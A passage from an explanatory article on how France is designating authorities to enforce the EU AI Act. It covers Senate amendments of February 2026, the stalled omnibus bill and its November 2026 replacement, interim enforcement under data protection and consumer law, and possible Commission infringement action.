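Thomas Dossus, an Ecologist, objected to the scheme of some 15 authorities. He thought it would be hard to follow and worried about the security of the information they would exchange. His amendment proposed five instead: the CNIL, the DGCCRF, the DGE, Arcom and Arcep. This list would have been easier for the public to understand, but it left out the medicines agency and the financial supervisor, the default choices in their fields under the AI Act. He withdrew the amendment at the request of Housseau and the minister, Sébastien Martin.

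Catherine Morin-Desailly, a senator who also sits on the CNIL, asked what resources the authorities would get and whether the amendments anticipated the changes to the AI Act that the EU was then negotiating. Martin pointed to the expertise that authorities could share through PEReN and ANSSI. He said the question about the EU changes was hard to answer while negotiations continued.

### What the Senate changed

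Senators adopted all 13 amendments but altered three of them. They gave Arcom sole charge of the transparency duties it would have shared with the DGCCRF, a decision Martin had left to them. This removes one of the overlaps that critics of the scheme had complained about, although the two authorities would still share enforcement of the ban on manipulative AI.

Senators also required the CNIL, when it consults Arcom, to give Arcom the information it needs, even if that information is confidential. Martin opposed this, arguing that the coordination rules already covered such exchanges and that a special exception to secrecy would be hard to interpret.

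The third change concerned an amendment that would have let the government complete the AI rules within six months by ordinance, a decree with the force of law. Senators agreed to this for regulatory sandboxes and France's overseas territories, but not for the bodies that protect fundamental rights, because they wanted Parliament itself to set those bodies' powers. Housseau told the government to bring a proposal to the National Assembly.

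The text that the Senate adopted on 18 February 2026 also filled some of the gaps in the September 2025 scheme:

- **Certification:** the medicines agency, ANSM, would become the notifying authority for AI in medical devices.
- **Credit scoring:** the ACPR could extend its supervision to companies that are not financial institutions but provide high-risk AI. This seems aimed at firms that sell scoring software to banks.
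- **Missing penalties:** a bank that skipped the required assessment of effects on fundamental rights could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The AI Act sets no fine of its own for this.
- **Critical infrastructure:** the government would name the supervisor for each sector by decree, so the statute itself would not mention the senior defence and security officials.

The text addresses the Conseil d'État's concern about double punishment in two ways. Authorities would exchange information to avoid pursuing the same conduct in parallel, which depends on their telling each other about a case early enough. When there are several penalties, the article on the radio frequency agency, ANFR, also limits their total to the highest single maximum if the possible fines exceed €35 million or 7% of turnover.

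Some of the new powers may conflict with the AI Act's requirement that authorities be impartial. For example, the transport minister, who also promotes the transport industry, could personally fine companies over AI in cable cars.

### One bill stalls and another arrives

The bill still needed the National Assembly's approval. On 3 December 2026, more than nine months after the Senate's vote, actuEL DJ reported that Parliament had not adopted it. Bertuzzi's sources were right that the AI provisions would cause little partisan conflict, at least in the Senate. But being in a 70-article bill that also covers gas networks, waste and fishing does little to help an uncontroversial chapter pass.

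Meanwhile, the AI Act changed. A Sénat report of May 2026 describes hurried negotiations to postpone duties due to apply in August. The European Parliament approved the revision on 16 June, according to Clubic's *Loi sur l'IA* (2026). Morin-Desailly's question had been a good one, because senators had voted on the designations before the act was revised and could not have assigned the two bans added that summer to an authority.

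This may be one reason the government wrote new provisions instead of relying on the old bill. It presented the new bill in cabinet on 25 November 2026. The new bill is shorter, at 52 articles, and its title no longer mentions the environment, transport, agriculture or fishing. It also comes with an impact study and a published opinion from the Conseil d'État, which the February amendments lacked.

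On the day the government presented the bill, Vie publique's official file listed neither the chamber that would take it first nor a date for debate. actuEL DJ called the bill's future uncertain in its headline and noted that the previous bill was still pending. The government also has only about three months to get the bill through both chambers, because Parliament usually stops sitting several weeks before a presidential election and the next one is in April 2027. The budget often takes up part of that time.

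The election could also delay the bill further. A new president may dissolve the National Assembly, and bills awaiting a vote there would then lapse. The next government could reintroduce the bill, but would first have to decide whether it agreed with the text.

Parliament also has to avoid passing two sets of AI rules. If deputies passed the older bill with the Senate's additions and then the new one, the second law would have to amend or replace the first. The simplest solution would be to drop the AI articles from one of the bills.

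### What French authorities can do in the meantime

The AI Act's bans and transparency duties are now in force in France, and the AI Office can already enforce them against the systems it supervises. The gap in enforcement mainly affects companies that build on someone else's model and organisations that use AI.

French authorities can sometimes reach the same conduct through other laws.

| Conduct | Who can act now | What is still missing |
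|---|---|---|
| An employer infers job applicants' emotions from video | CNIL, under data protection law | The AI Act's higher maximum fine |
| A chatbot manipulates users into spending money | DGCCRF, under consumer law | Action against manipulation with no commercial aim |
| Someone publishes a sexual deepfake without consent | Police and prosecutors, under criminal law | An AI Act fine for a provider that built in no safeguards |
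| A company publishes a deepfake without a label | DGCCRF, if it misleads consumers | A fine for the missing label itself |

Data protection law is the strongest substitute. Under this law, the CNIL fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 for collecting photographs of people's faces from the internet to build a search engine. The AI Act now also bans such untargeted scraping. The CNIL has also prepared for its new role. It made AI one of the priorities of its plan for 2025 to 2028, according to an Assemblée nationale record, and told Housseau that it already had specialised teams.

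Other laws, however, apply only under certain conditions. Consumer law protects people in their dealings with businesses, so it does not help an employee whose manager uses a manipulative system. Data protection law applies only if the system processes personal data.

The delay may also give companies lasting protection from some fines. The Conseil constitutionnel applies the ban on retroactive punishment to administrative fines as well as criminal penalties. Since the AI Act has each state set its own penalties, a French authority probably could not fine a company under the Act for conduct that ended before the French law took effect. It could still order the company to correct a system that remained in use, and fine it for breaches that continued.

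A French company that sells its system in other member states has less protection, because authorities there can act in their own markets. France might then have to take similar action, but no French authority yet has the power to do so under the AI Act.

### Pressure from the Commission

In May 2025 the Commission decided to refer five EU countries, not including France, to the Court of Justice over a similar delay. EU countries had until February 2024 to name a coordinator under the Digital Services Act, but these five had not named one or had not given it the necessary powers.

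That took 15 months. At the same pace, a case over the AI Act would have reached the Court in November 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has opened proceedings against France or any other state that missed the August 2025 deadline.

The Commission would have a simple legal case, since the 2026 amendments left that deadline in place. Singling out France would be harder politically, because many other states also appeared to be late.
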